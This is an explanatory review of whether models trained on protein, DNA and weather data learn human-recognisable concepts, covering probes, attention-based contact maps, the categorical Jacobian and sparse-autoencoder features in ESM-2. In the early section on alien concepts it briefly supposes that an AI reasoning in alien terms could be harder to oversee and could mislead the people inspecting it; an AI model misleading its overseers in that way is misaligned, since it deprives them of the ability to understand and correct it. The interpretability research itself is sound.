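# Human-recognizable concepts found inside models trained on protein, genomic and physical data

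## The worry about alien concepts and the models that test it

Neural networks now learn from the amino-acid sequences of proteins, the letters of DNA, counts of gene activity, weather records and simulations of moving fluids, scientific data that have little to do with language or pictures. These networks receive no definitions, but they form internal categories as they learn to fill in or continue their data. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they work inside, have examined many of these models and found categories that biologists and physicists had already named, including the spiral stretches of proteins, the borders between parts of genes, and tropical cyclones. These findings bear on the open question of whether an AI system that learns from data unlike anything people perceive will come to rely on concepts that people cannot understand.

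Researchers have long found recognisable categories inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recounts that in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised what an image-recognition network had learned and found edges in its early layers and more complex patterns deeper in. Others soon found single units in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Those networks had learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, so it is not very surprising that some of their categories resemble human ones. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, by Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), raises the same point against claims that all capable systems converge on one picture of the world. The networks behind those claims learned mostly from human scenes and human labels, and a fair test needs data further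 removed from both, such as data on proteins, genomes and fluids.

### The argument

The intuition behind the worry owes much to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *umwelt*, the part of the world that an animal's senses detect. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, Uexküll (1934) described a tick that detects butyric acid, a compound in mammalian sweat, and nothing else in its surroundings. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) argued that the experience of bats, which navigate by echoes, has a specific character that humans cannot conceive of.

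Applied to neural networks, the thought becomes an argument with three premises:

1. A learner's concepts depend on the data from which it learns.
2. Protein, genomic and physical data come through channels that people lack.
3. Concepts that depend on such data lie outside human reach.

Models trained on these data would then rely on alien abstractions, internal categories that people could grasp only with great difficulty or not at all.

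People who argue that models will learn alien concepts usually mean only some of a model's concepts, so a single recognisable one does not refute them. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) names three pressures towards alien abstractions: there may be many ways to divide reality into concepts, some abstractions may be more useful than ours, and the true structure of the world may be far from our picture of it. The essay predicts that these pressures will affect theoretical concepts, such as those of a new physics, much more than concepts of dogs or tables. If a system reasons in alien terms, oversight will be harder, because people inspecting it will have trouble working out why it acts as it does and it will be able to mislead them more easily.

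*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, the stronger view that an AI's internal ontology (its basic categories) could not faithfully represent human concepts at all. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* (2026) extends the worry to the output of AI-run science, which may be expressed in concepts that do not map onto ours, even if nobody looks inside the machine.

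Premise 1 concerns what determines a learner's concepts. Bosch and colleagues hold that a network, like an animal, has an umwelt, which is determined by its architecture, training data and objective. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of two systems with the same goals that look at the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first can be expected to form a category for blue. The post argues against the natural abstraction hypothesis, John Wentworth's proposal that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on the same summaries of the world.

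Premise 2 seems almost obvious. Nobody perceives the order of amino acids in a protein or the humidity five kilometres above the Pacific; people learn these things from sequencing machines, satellites and weather balloons. Premise 3 needs more support, because it moves from what people cannot sense to what they cannot understand.

### New access and new concepts

A learner can outperform people by detecting something they cannot sense, without having any concept they lack. For example, Bosch and colleagues note that bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us. People still understand what ultraviolet light is, and a suitable camera shows them the patterns.

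A novel concept would be a category that people cannot form even when they have the data. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community in which lifespans are falling for no known reason. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, court rulings and traffic data, and identifies one crucial factor whose instances are some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might turn out to be an undetected disease, in which case people lacked only a name for it. Or it might fit none of our categories, such as disease or violence, and people would struggle to say what sort of thing they were looking for. Cappelen and Dever allow that we might still learn the category from enough examples, which makes alienness a matter of degree.

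Philosophers drew this distinction well before anyone applied it to AI. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn separates perceptual closure, the inability to perceive a property, from cognitive closure, the inability to form a concept of it. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot form the concept of an electron. Perceptual closure entails cognitive closure only in what McGinn calls a Humean mind, whose ideas are all copies of sense impressions. For such a mind, premise 3 would hold automatically. Human minds are not Humean, since humans do atomic physics, but McGinn thinks they too have limits and that the explanation of consciousness lies beyond them.

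Nagel's bat example gives the worry about alien concepts only limited support, because Nagel restricts his point to experience. He says a Martian scientist without sight could understand lightning as a physical phenomenon and would miss only the human, visual way of conceiving it. The worry that a protein model uses alien abstractions does not depend on whether the model has experiences.

In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) argues against McGinn that a way of representing something is distinct from the thing represented. A bat locates a fly by echo and a frog locates it by sight, but they locate the same fly. A neural network may therefore represent something as ordinary as a helix in a thoroughly unfamiliar numerical form. Vlerick also objects to judging what humans can understand by what the unaided mind can do. Chemists have no sense organ for acidity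 but can identify acids with litmus paper, and people have used mathematics and instruments to reach theories that no one could have reached without them. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) distinguishes having a correct theory from finding it intelligible. An abstraction that people could write down as an equation but never understand intuitively would fall under the "great difficulty" half of the definition.

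### Proteins, genomes and fluids

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty standard kinds that biologists write as letters. A typical chain contains a few hundred amino acids, which are called residues once they are in the chain. The chain folds into a shape, called its fold, that largely determines what the protein does. Parts of the chain form regular local shapes, which biologists call secondary structure. These include the alpha helix, a spiral with about 3.6 residues per turn, and the beta strand, an almost straight stretch that usually lies beside other strands in a sheet.

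Two residues are in contact if they are close together in the folded protein, even if they are a hundred places apart in the sequence. A common cutoff is eight ångströms (eight ten-billionths of a metre). Contacts leave traces in sequences through coevolution. When one of two touching residues mutates, a matching change in the other can keep the protein working, so the two positions tend to vary together across thousands of related proteins. Other sequence patterns are associated with function. A motif is a short recurring pattern of residues, such as one that binds a metal ion, while a domain is a longer section that usually folds as a unit and appears in many proteins. Curators record these features in databases such as Swiss-Prot, and each label they attach to a stretch of sequence is called an annotation.

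A protein language model learns from amino acid sequences alone, without annotations of shape or function. In training, ESM-2, a widely studied model from Meta, receives a natural sequence with about 15 per cent of its amino acids hidden. For each hidden place, it outputs a probability for each of the twenty kinds of amino acid. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss, which is the sum, over the hidden places, of −log *p*(true amino acid | visible amino acids). A confident wrong guess adds far more to the loss than a confident correct one, which adds almost nothing.

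DNA is written in four letters. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, which often carries the instructions for a protein. In animals and plants, those instructions are usually split into exons, which stay in the finished RNA, separated by introns, which the cell cuts out. Whether a gene is active depends partly on transcription factors, proteins that attach to short, characteristic DNA sequences and raise or lower the activity of nearby genes. These sequences, often six to twelve letters long, are also motifs.

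A genomic language model such as Evo 2 predicts each DNA letter from the letters before it. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model was trained on nine trillion base pairs, or letters, from all domains of life and can take into account a million letters at once. The letters are not labelled to show where a gene or an exon begins. Related models work on gene expression, the number of RNA copies of each gene in a cell, and many of them learn by predicting counts hidden from them during training.

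Physics emulators take in numbers on a grid, such as the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at points across the globe and at many heights. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. To forecast further, it takes its own predictions as input and repeats the process. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. Walrus does much the same for simulated fluids and other continuous media. Neither model has "storm" or "vortex" among its inputs, although people chose which quantities to record.

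### Inside a network

A network processes its input in stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for each position in the input. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers that each produce 320 numbers for every amino acid. Early activations mostly reflect the amino acid itself, while later ones also reflect its surroundings because the layers pass information between positions.

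Protein language models pass information between positions in a sequence by attention. For each position, the network assigns every position in the sequence a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and blends in information from the others in proportion. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Each head's weights form a table with one entry per pair of positions, which researchers can compare directly with a map of which residues touch. Evo 2 combines attention with other ways of mixing information along the sequence, and GraphCast passes messages between neighbouring points on a mesh.

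One might hope to find a concept in a single number of the activation, a single neuron, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed list of weights *w*, one per number in the activation *h*, and it turns the whole list into one score:

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₃₂₀*h*₃₂₀

If a direction's score is high at residues inside helices and low elsewhere, the direction corresponds to helices, even though no individual neuron does. The two main ways to find directions are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier that learns its weights from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels. Each of these directions, together with the inputs that activate it, is called a feature.

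### Four grades of finding

"The model has learned what a helix is" can mean several things, and researchers don't always specify which they mean. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the verbs in interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims can be read as stronger than the evidence supports, which the paper attributes more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable results. Four grades of finding need separate names.

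A concept is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the activations. This shows only that the information is present, not that it is in a readily usable form. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs a great deal of further processing. Researchers prefer linear probes, which compute little more than the score above, because a powerful probe could compute the concept from almost any input. Even a simple probe may track the wrong property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) relays an objection from Levinstein and Herrmann that one can seldom tell whether a probe tracks the intended property or another that happened to accompany it in the labelled examples. Some amino acids occur in helices more often than others, so a probe for helices might succeed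 partly by counting those amino acids.

A concept is *unsought* if it turns up without anyone having supplied it. In probing, researchers choose a category and test whether the activations contain it, so categories that biologists never thought of go untested. Sparse autoencoders and clustering derive categories from the model's activations, and people match them to names afterwards. Finding a helix this way is better evidence that the category matters in the model's internal organisation than finding one with a probe, though a person or another AI system still has to recognise it as a helix.

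A concept is *used* if the model's predictions depend on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws a parallel with the human brain. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. The usual test is an intervention, in which researchers remove or alter the relevant part of the activation, run the rest of the network, and check whether the output changes as expected for that concept. This grade bears directly on the worry because an alien abstraction is by definition something a model relies on.

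A concept has the *same boundaries* as ours if the model's version covers the same cases. The measures are precision (*P*), the share of a feature's active positions that carry the human label, and recall (*R*), the share of labelled positions where the feature is active. Their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), is the F1 score. Simon and Zou describe a feature in ESM-2 that is active at two conserved positions in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. On the 45 such enzymes in the test set, its precision is perfect, but the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so recall is 0.011 and F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou then calculate recall per domain instead of per amino acid, counting a domain as covered if the feature is active anywhere in it, and recall rises to 1.0. This adjustment is reasonable for testing whether the model can tell these enzymes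 from others, but it cannot show that the model has the biologist's concept of the domain, because the feature is active at only two of the amino acids the curator labelled.

These grades are not ordered, so a concept can meet some of them without meeting others. A probe can decode a concept that the model never uses. A model can also use a category that researchers found without looking for it, but whose boundaries are not where any biologist would have drawn them.

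### Undercutting and sidestepping

A finding of any grade can *undercut* the worry by giving reason to reject one of its premises. It can also *sidestep* the worry, which means that the finding is about equally likely whether the worry is true or false. In that case, *P*(*F* | *W*) and *P*(*F* | not *W*) are about equal for the finding *F* and the worry *W*, so *F* barely changes the odds on *W*.

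Suppose that a protein model relies on a thousand internal categories and that biologists recognise fifty of them. A successful probe for helices would not test the narrower form of the worry, on which only some of the categories are alien, because the probe would work equally well whether the other 950 were ordinary details of protein chemistry or beyond anyone's understanding. Suppose instead that researchers switched off everything except the fifty and the model predicted hidden amino acids almost as accurately as before. That would count against premise 3, because data that people cannot perceive would have led the model to concepts that people already had, and any alien concepts would add little to its accuracy.

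## Residue contacts and secondary structure in protein language models: evidence from probes and attention

Residue contacts and secondary structure were among the first concepts researchers looked for inside protein language models, because labels for both are plentiful. Structural biologists have measured atomic positions in many thousands of proteins, and a short program can compute from those positions which residues touch and which belong to a helix. Researchers could therefore start from a human category and test whether a model's activations or attention contained it.

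### Why sequences carry traces of shape

Touching residues coevolve because natural selection acts on folded proteins. Suppose residues 30 and 80 touch, and their opposite charges hold them together. The protein's living relatives would then often have lysine (positive) at position 30 and glutamate (negative) at position 80, or the reverse, but rarely two like charges.

A network that fills in hidden amino acids can lower its loss by learning which positions vary together. If the two arrangements are equally common, a prediction at position 30 that ignores position 80 has a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If position 80 indicates the right amino acid 95 per cent of the time, using it lowers the average loss to about 0.20.

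Biologists were using the same signal before protein language models existed. They lined up related sequences in a table, a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each protein and a column for each equivalent position. Plain correlation between columns is a poor guide to contact, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also tend to vary together. The remedy is to fit one statistical model, a Potts model, to all the columns at once. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, trace this idea to Lapedes and colleagues in 1999 and to two groups that revived it in 2008 and 2009. The model gives the probability of amino acid *a* at position *i*, given the rest of the sequence:

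*p*(*x*ᵢ = *a* | rest) ∝ exp( *V*ᵢ(*a*) + Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ(*a*, *x*ⱼ) )

Here *V*ᵢ(*a*) reflects how common *a* is at position *i*, and *W*ᵢⱼ is a 20 × 20 table of couplings between the amino acids at *i* and those at *j*. Because the fit estimates all the couplings together, it can account for the link between A and C through their couplings to B. To score a pair of positions, researchers square the 400 entries of its table, add them up and take the square root. High-scoring pairs are usually in contact. However, the method needs a new fit and many related sequences for every protein family.

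### Contacts in representations and attention heads

A protein language model uses one set of parameters for all protein families and takes a single sequence as input, with no alignment. In *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning to 250 million protein sequences* (released in 2019, published in 2021), Rives, Meier and colleagues tested what such a model learns. According to Rao and colleagues, this was the first study of protein models built on the transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models, and it recovered contacts from the activations using linear projections trained on known structures. *MSA Transformer*, a paper on a related model, cites the study as evidence that these models also learn secondary structure and function.

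The 2020 version of the work used a probe that multiplies the activations *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ of two residues by two learned matrices and compares the results:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*h*ᵢ*W*₁) · (*h*ⱼ*W*₂) + *b*

This formula is simple, but it has many weights. ESM-1b, the predecessor of ESM-2, has 1,280 activations per residue, so with projections of 512 numbers the two matrices hold about 1.3 million weights. A probe of that size, trained on thousands of structures, might itself be learning some protein biology.

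Attention offers a more direct test, since each head produces a number for every pair of residues. Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) examined five protein models in *BERTology Meets Biology*. For each head, they took the pairs with an attention weight above 0.3 and calculated the share in contact, leaving out contacts between residues fewer than six places apart in the sequence. In the best head of each model, this share ranged from 44.5 to 63.2 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent of all pairs in the data. They suggest that attending to a hidden residue's contacts helps the model predict it.

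They also checked that chance could not produce these figures. Picking the best of several hundred heads inflates the result, so they corrected the significance tests for the number of heads. They tried a network with random weights and another trained on shuffled sequences, and neither produced any attention weights above 0.3. When they shuffled the real attention weights, the alignment with contacts largely vanished. None of these checks controls for distance along the chain. Contacts are more common between residues ten places apart than between residues two hundred apart, so a head that attended mostly to moderately close neighbours would exceed the 1.3 per cent background without tracking contacts. This is unlikely to account for a figure of 63 per cent, but it does mean that comparing the head with the background rate overstates how well it tracks contacts.

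### A contact map from twenty proteins

Rao and colleagues used a three-step method to predict residue contacts from attention maps, and they scored the predictions separately for residue pairs at different distances along the chain. Their main model, ESM-1b, has 33 layers with 20 attention heads each, so it produces 660 attention maps for each protein.

1. *Symmetrise each map.* Residue 10 can attend to residue 50 without residue 50 attending to residue 10, whereas contact is mutual. Each map *A* is therefore added to its mirror image: *F*ᵢⱼ = *A*ᵢⱼ + *A*ⱼᵢ.
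2. *Apply the average product correction.* Some residues attract attention from everywhere. The correction subtracts the score that a pair would have if only the overall popularity of its two members mattered: *a*ᵢⱼ = *F*ᵢⱼ − *F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ / *F*, where *F*ᵢ and *F*ⱼ are the totals for the two residues and *F* is the total of the whole map. Biologists devised this correction for alignments, in which some positions vary along with everything else.
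3. *Fit a logistic regression.* The regression gives each head *h* a weight *β*ₕ and converts the weighted sum into a probability of contact: *p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*₀ − Σₕ *β*ₕ*a*ᵢⱼₕ)). A penalty on large weights drives most of them to zero.

An invented example shows what the correction does. In a protein of 100 residues, each row of an attention map sums to 1, so the symmetrised map sums to 200. Suppose residue 10 has a symmetrised score of 0.50 with both residue 50 and residue 70. The scores total 2.0 for residue 10, 2.5 for residue 50 and 40 for residue 70, which receives attention from all over the protein. Residue 10's corrected score is 0.50 − (2.0 × 2.5)/200 = 0.475 with residue 50 and 0.50 − (2.0 × 40)/200 = 0.10 with residue 70. If this head has a weight of 10, all other heads have a weight of zero and the constant *β*₀ is −4, the regression gives a contact probability of 0.68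 for residues 10 and 50 and 0.05 for residues 10 and 70.

Rao and colleagues fit the regression on 20 proteins of known structure and tested it on 14,842 others. For a protein of length *L*, they took the *L* highest-scoring pairs at least 24 positions apart in the sequence and counted how many were real contacts. They compared the results with those of Gremlin, a leading program that fits Potts models.

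| Method | Structures used for fitting | Long-range precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gremlin, given the sequences ESM-1b learned from | none | 31.3 |
| Gremlin, given larger alignments | none | 39.3 |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 20, to choose the head | 29.3 |
| ESM-1b, plain average of ten best heads | 20, to choose the heads | 38.5 |
| ESM-1b, regression | 1 | 39.2 |
| ESM-1b, regression | 20 | 41.1 |
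| ESM-1b, regression fitted to Gremlin's predictions | none | 39.9 |

The lower rows of the table give the best evidence of what the model itself had learned. A single head with no fitted weights performs nearly as well as a Potts model built from the same sequences. The regression also works when it is trained only on Gremlin's predictions, without any known structures. Fitting it to one protein is less reliable than it appears from the table. Over 100 random choices of that protein, precision averaged 35.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 8.9. With 20 proteins, the choice made little difference.

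Contact precision also rose linearly as ESM-1b got better at predicting hidden amino acids during training. One would expect this if contacts help with the task, but two abilities can improve together without one depending on the other.

The model's errors show how the contacts it predicts differ from contacts as biologists define them. Most false contacts lie within a few positions of a true one, and many would count as correct under a slightly looser definition of contact. Others are further off. In one protein, ESM-1b predicted a cluster of contacts that do not occur within the folded chain. This protein works as a pair of identical chains, and the predicted contacts occur between the two copies. Structural biologists distinguish contacts within a chain from contacts between chains, but both kinds constrain evolution in much the same way, so a model that learns from sequences has little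 basis for separating them.

### Secondary structure and the order of the layers

The same attention maps also contain information about secondary structure. In an alpha helix, residues three or four places apart sit close together, while strands have a different local pattern. Rao and colleagues trained another regression on the attention between each residue and its neighbours up to five places away on either side. With 100 training proteins, it classified residues as helix, strand or neither with 79.3 per cent accuracy. Some of that accuracy would be possible from the amino acids alone. Sparse autoencoders also find features for helices and strands.

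Vig and colleagues trained probes on each layer of one model and found that secondary structure became readable in the lower layers, before binding sites and contacts. Information about contacts built up in the activations over many layers but appeared in the attention weights only in the last one or two. A probe on activations therefore shows the layer where information becomes available, which may not be the layer where the network uses it.

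In *High-resolution dissection of concept acquisition in different families of protein language models*, Whitfield, Marty and colleagues (2026) conducted a much broader survey, testing 22 concepts from annotations of human proteins in each layer of eight models from the ESM-2 and AMPLIFY families. Early layers best captured basic chemical properties and short motifs, the following layers secondary structure, and middle layers whole domains. How readily linear probes could find the concepts depended more on the amount of training data and computation than on the number of parameters. Because all 22 concepts came from human annotations, the survey does not show what else the layers contain.

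### What a probe cannot show

A probe may succeed because the model represents a concept or because the probe learned the task during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to distinguish these cases in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a study of language models. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels would have a selectivity of only five points, so its high accuracy would be weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

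This test must be adapted for proteins because there are only twenty amino acids, and almost any probe could memorise a random label for each. A more demanding control would give a random label to each of the 8,000 possible runs of three amino acids and compare the probe's accuracy on those labels with its accuracy on helices.

The contact regression has less need of such a control. It has 661 adjustable numbers, most of them zero after fitting, and its inputs are attention weights without the amino acids behind them, so it cannot memorise, for instance, that pairs of cysteines often touch. Contacts are almost explicit in the attention weights, whereas decoding them from the activations takes many more labelled structures. On 15 difficult proteins from a structure-prediction contest, Rao and colleagues found that the larger activation probe from Rives and colleagues reached a long-range precision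 of 11.2 per cent after training on 20 structures, which was worse than the best single attention head. The probe needed 14,257 structures to reach 20.1 per cent, while the regression reached 18.6 per cent with 20 structures.

Control tasks do not help when a probe or an attention head tracks something that only accompanies the intended concept. In the smallest model that Vig and colleagues studied, one head in the eleventh layer directs 64 per cent of its strong attention to residues that cells chemically modify after building the protein, which make up 0.8 per cent of positions. The same head directs 49 per cent to binding sites. It is also the model's top head for cysteine, which receives 83 per cent of its attention but makes up only 1.3 per cent of residues. Cysteines often bind metals and undergo modification, so a head that only detected cysteine could score well on both binding sites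 and modified residues.

It is still unclear whether protein language models use the contact and secondary structure information found in them to make predictions. Vig and colleagues describe their analyses as purely associative. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, add that attention captures only one step of a network's computation and does not necessarily reflect what drives a prediction.

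### Remembered motifs or the physics of folding

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, went beyond association by changing the input. They replaced each residue of a protein with each of the twenty amino acids in turn and recorded how ESM-2's predictions shifted at every other position. They call the resulting table the categorical Jacobian:

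*J*(*i*, *a*, *j*, *b*) = *f*(sequence with *a* at position *i*)ⱼ,ᵦ − *f*(original sequence)ⱼ,ᵦ

In this formula, *f*ⱼ,ᵦ is the model's score for amino acid *b* at position *j*. The table contains 400 numbers for each pair of positions, and researchers can reduce these to a single contact score as they do for a Potts model. Applying the same procedure to a Potts model returns its couplings *W* exactly, so researchers can compare the two kinds of model directly.

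On 1,431 proteins, 80 per cent of the top-scoring long-range pairs from the Jacobian were real contacts. A linear coevolution model fitted to each family's alignment reached 67 per cent, and a predictor trained on ESM-2's attention with known structures reached 87 per cent. The Jacobian uses no labels and measures the model's own predictions, so it provides evidence, as attention could not, that ESM-2's prediction for one residue depends strongly on the residues that touch it.

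Zhang and colleagues weighed three possible explanations for this dependence: that ESM-2 has learned the physics of how protein chains fold, that it has memorized a separate set of couplings for each protein family, or that it has memorized couplings between short segments that many families share.

The evidence was weakest for the idea that ESM-2 knows how proteins fold. It does better on proteins with many relatives in its training data, which should make no difference to a model that had learned the physics. Zhang and colleagues also collected 18 protein variants that lack part of a normally folded domain. One is a variant of human myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, that is missing two helices. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, gave the rest of the protein almost the same shape as in the complete version, even though this exposes a water-repelling surface where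 the helices should be. The variant probably would not fold this way, but nobody has measured the real shapes of these variants. AlphaFold2, which works from alignments, made the same apparent mistake.

To test whether ESM-2 relies on whole families or short segments to predict contacts, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein except two 11-residue segments that touch, then gradually revealed more of it. Revealing the residues beside the segments restored the predicted contact about three times as effectively as revealing the same number at random. For half of the segment pairs with centres 15 places apart, about 16 extra residues on each side were enough. The prediction often changed abruptly. In a starch-binding protein, ESM-2 missed a contact between two helices with 13 residues revealed on each side and predicted it fully with 14.

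A rough parameter count supports the same conclusion. A model would need about 261 billion numbers to store couplings for every pair of positions in 20,000 families of 256-residue proteins, but only about 4 billion to store them for the pairs that touch, assuming four contacts per residue. ESM-2 improves little beyond about 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly looks up pairs of interacting motifs, though they do not rule out that it also recognises whole folds.

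Some of the measured success may come from overlap between the test proteins and the training data. Thorstenson (2026) compared attention heads with the categorical Jacobian and found that both scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower on proteins selected to avoid this overlap. Thorstenson treats that drop as an upper bound on the overlap's effect. Both methods also lost the contact signal in two causal models, which predict each amino acid only from those before it. *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* reports that features in ESM-2 are more confined to neighbourhoods of the folded protein than those in RITA, a causal model, at every depth compared. The prominence of contacts therefore seems to depend on how a model is trained as well as on its data.

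If the motif account is right, ESM-2 relies on something very close to the Potts models that biologists had already written down. This is a case of a network learning a human concept from data that people cannot perceive. It is weak evidence about whether the rest of the network uses human concepts, because learning contacts reduces the loss so much that we would expect a model to learn them even if most of its other abstractions were unfamiliar to people.

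### Motifs that switch on domains

Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, examined what happens inside ESM-2 during the abrupt changes that Zhang and colleagues had found. They chose two proteins in which revealing a few more residues makes a predicted contact appear. In MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, revealing two more residues raises the contact score from 0.02 to 0.58. In TOP2, an enzyme that untangles DNA, revealing four more raises it from 0.06 to 0.86.

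The researchers ran the model on both versions of each sequence and described its activations with sparse-autoencoder features. In the run where the contact appeared, they replaced one feature at one position with its value from the run where the contact did not appear. If the contact score fell, the prediction depended on that feature. Of the millions of combinations of feature and position, 2,401 in MetXA (0.022 per cent) and 1,801 in TOP2 (0.015 per cent) were enough to preserve 70 per cent of the score.

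Many of the important features in an early layer respond to very short patterns, such as an isoleucine two places further along. In later layers, some respond to whole domains. When Nainani and colleagues disabled the motif features, the domain features that depended on them weakened, so domain recognition depends on detecting the motifs. This complicates the view that the model only looks up pairs of segments, since recognising a domain is closer to recognising a family. Both accounts could hold if a few motifs are enough to identify the domain. The evidence comes from two proteins, both chosen for their sharp transitions, so it cannot show how common this is. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) found that removing features linked to the local geometry of the chain in a smaller ESM-2 shifts the predicted contacts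 accordingly.

Recognizable biological concepts describe only some of the features that the model uses to predict contacts. In the twelfth layer, the predicted contact in MetXA depended on 50 combinations of feature and position, and Nainani and colleagues identified eight of them as domain detectors. They could not readily assign roles to most of the others by inspection, although later tests showed that some unlabelled features in an earlier layer were simple motif detectors. The named features also did not always behave as their names suggest. In the eighth layer, disabling the feature for MetXA's own domain removed about 10 per cent of the score that the layer's features could account for, while disabling features for domains that MetXA is not known to contain removed 38 per cent. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. The features may instead track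 something the domains share, in which case the domain names are only approximate labels.

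## Named features found without labels in protein models

Nainani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to trace motif and domain features inside ESM-2. Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels, so they are better suited than probes to searching for concepts that humans don't already recognize, but the results depend a good deal on how researchers name the features afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

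The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. Each layer of the smallest ESM-2 has 320 neurons, so only 320 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but many thousands can be nearly at right angles. Two directions picked at random in 320 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√320, or 0.056, on a scale where 0 means at right angles and 1 means the same direction.

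These overlaps cause interference. If ten concepts are active at full strength, they disturb the score for an eleventh by about √10 × 0.056, or 0.18, which a network can tolerate. With 300 active, the disturbance is about 0.97, as large as a real signal. Superposition therefore works only for concepts that are absent most of the time. Many protein concepts are this rare, since few residues bind zinc or belong to an enzyme's active site.

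A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes a layer's activation *x* for one amino acid and computes a value for each feature *i*:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ)

Training sets the weights *w*ᵢ and the constants *b* and *c*ᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of dictionary directions *d*ᵢ, each in proportion to the value of its feature:

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

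The autoencoders of Simon and Zou have 10,240 features per layer, or 32 for each neuron. With that much room, the decoder could rebuild every activation by copying the neurons one at a time, which would explain nothing. The loss therefore includes a charge for activity as well as for error:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

An example with two neurons shows why the second term helps. Suppose that residues in helices often raise both neurons to 1, and that every dictionary direction has length 1. A dictionary that copies the neurons needs a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2 to rebuild this activation, while a single direction along the diagonal needs only √2, or about 1.41. The smaller total reduces the penalty, so training tends to place a dictionary direction wherever activations often point. In this example, that direction would correspond to helices, even though no term in the loss refers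 to them.

The penalty also lowers the values of useful features. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, used an alternative called TopK. It keeps the *k* largest feature values for each amino acid, sets the rest to zero and trains on the reconstruction error alone. Several of their autoencoders allow 64 active features out of 4,096. They chose TopK because it reconstructs activations more accurately at a given level of sparsity and lets researchers set that level directly.

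To test whether activations rebuilt from a dictionary keep the information ESM-2 uses, Simon and Zou substituted them for the originals and measured how well the model still predicted amino acids. They set 0 per cent as the performance with the layer set to zeros and 100 per cent as the original performance. The six layers scored between 98.4 and 100 per cent. This scale is generous because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage. Simon and Zou also kept every feature, named and unnamed, so the scores do not measure how well ESM-2 would predict with the named features alone.

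### Matching features to Swiss-Prot

To name the features, Simon and Zou took 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot and converted the curators' annotations into labels on individual amino acids, which gave 433 concepts to test. They rescaled each feature so that its highest value was 1 and counted it as active above a threshold. They tried five thresholds, calculated the feature's F1 score against each concept and kept the best result. A feature matched a concept if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on one half of the proteins and again on the other half. They tested single neurons the same way.

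| | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matched to a concept, at most | 46 | 2,548 |
| Matched share | 14% | 25% |
| Distinct concepts covered | 15 | 143 |

When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, none of the features matched a biological concept. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports 2,309 matched features instead of 2,548, but the same figures for neurons and concepts.

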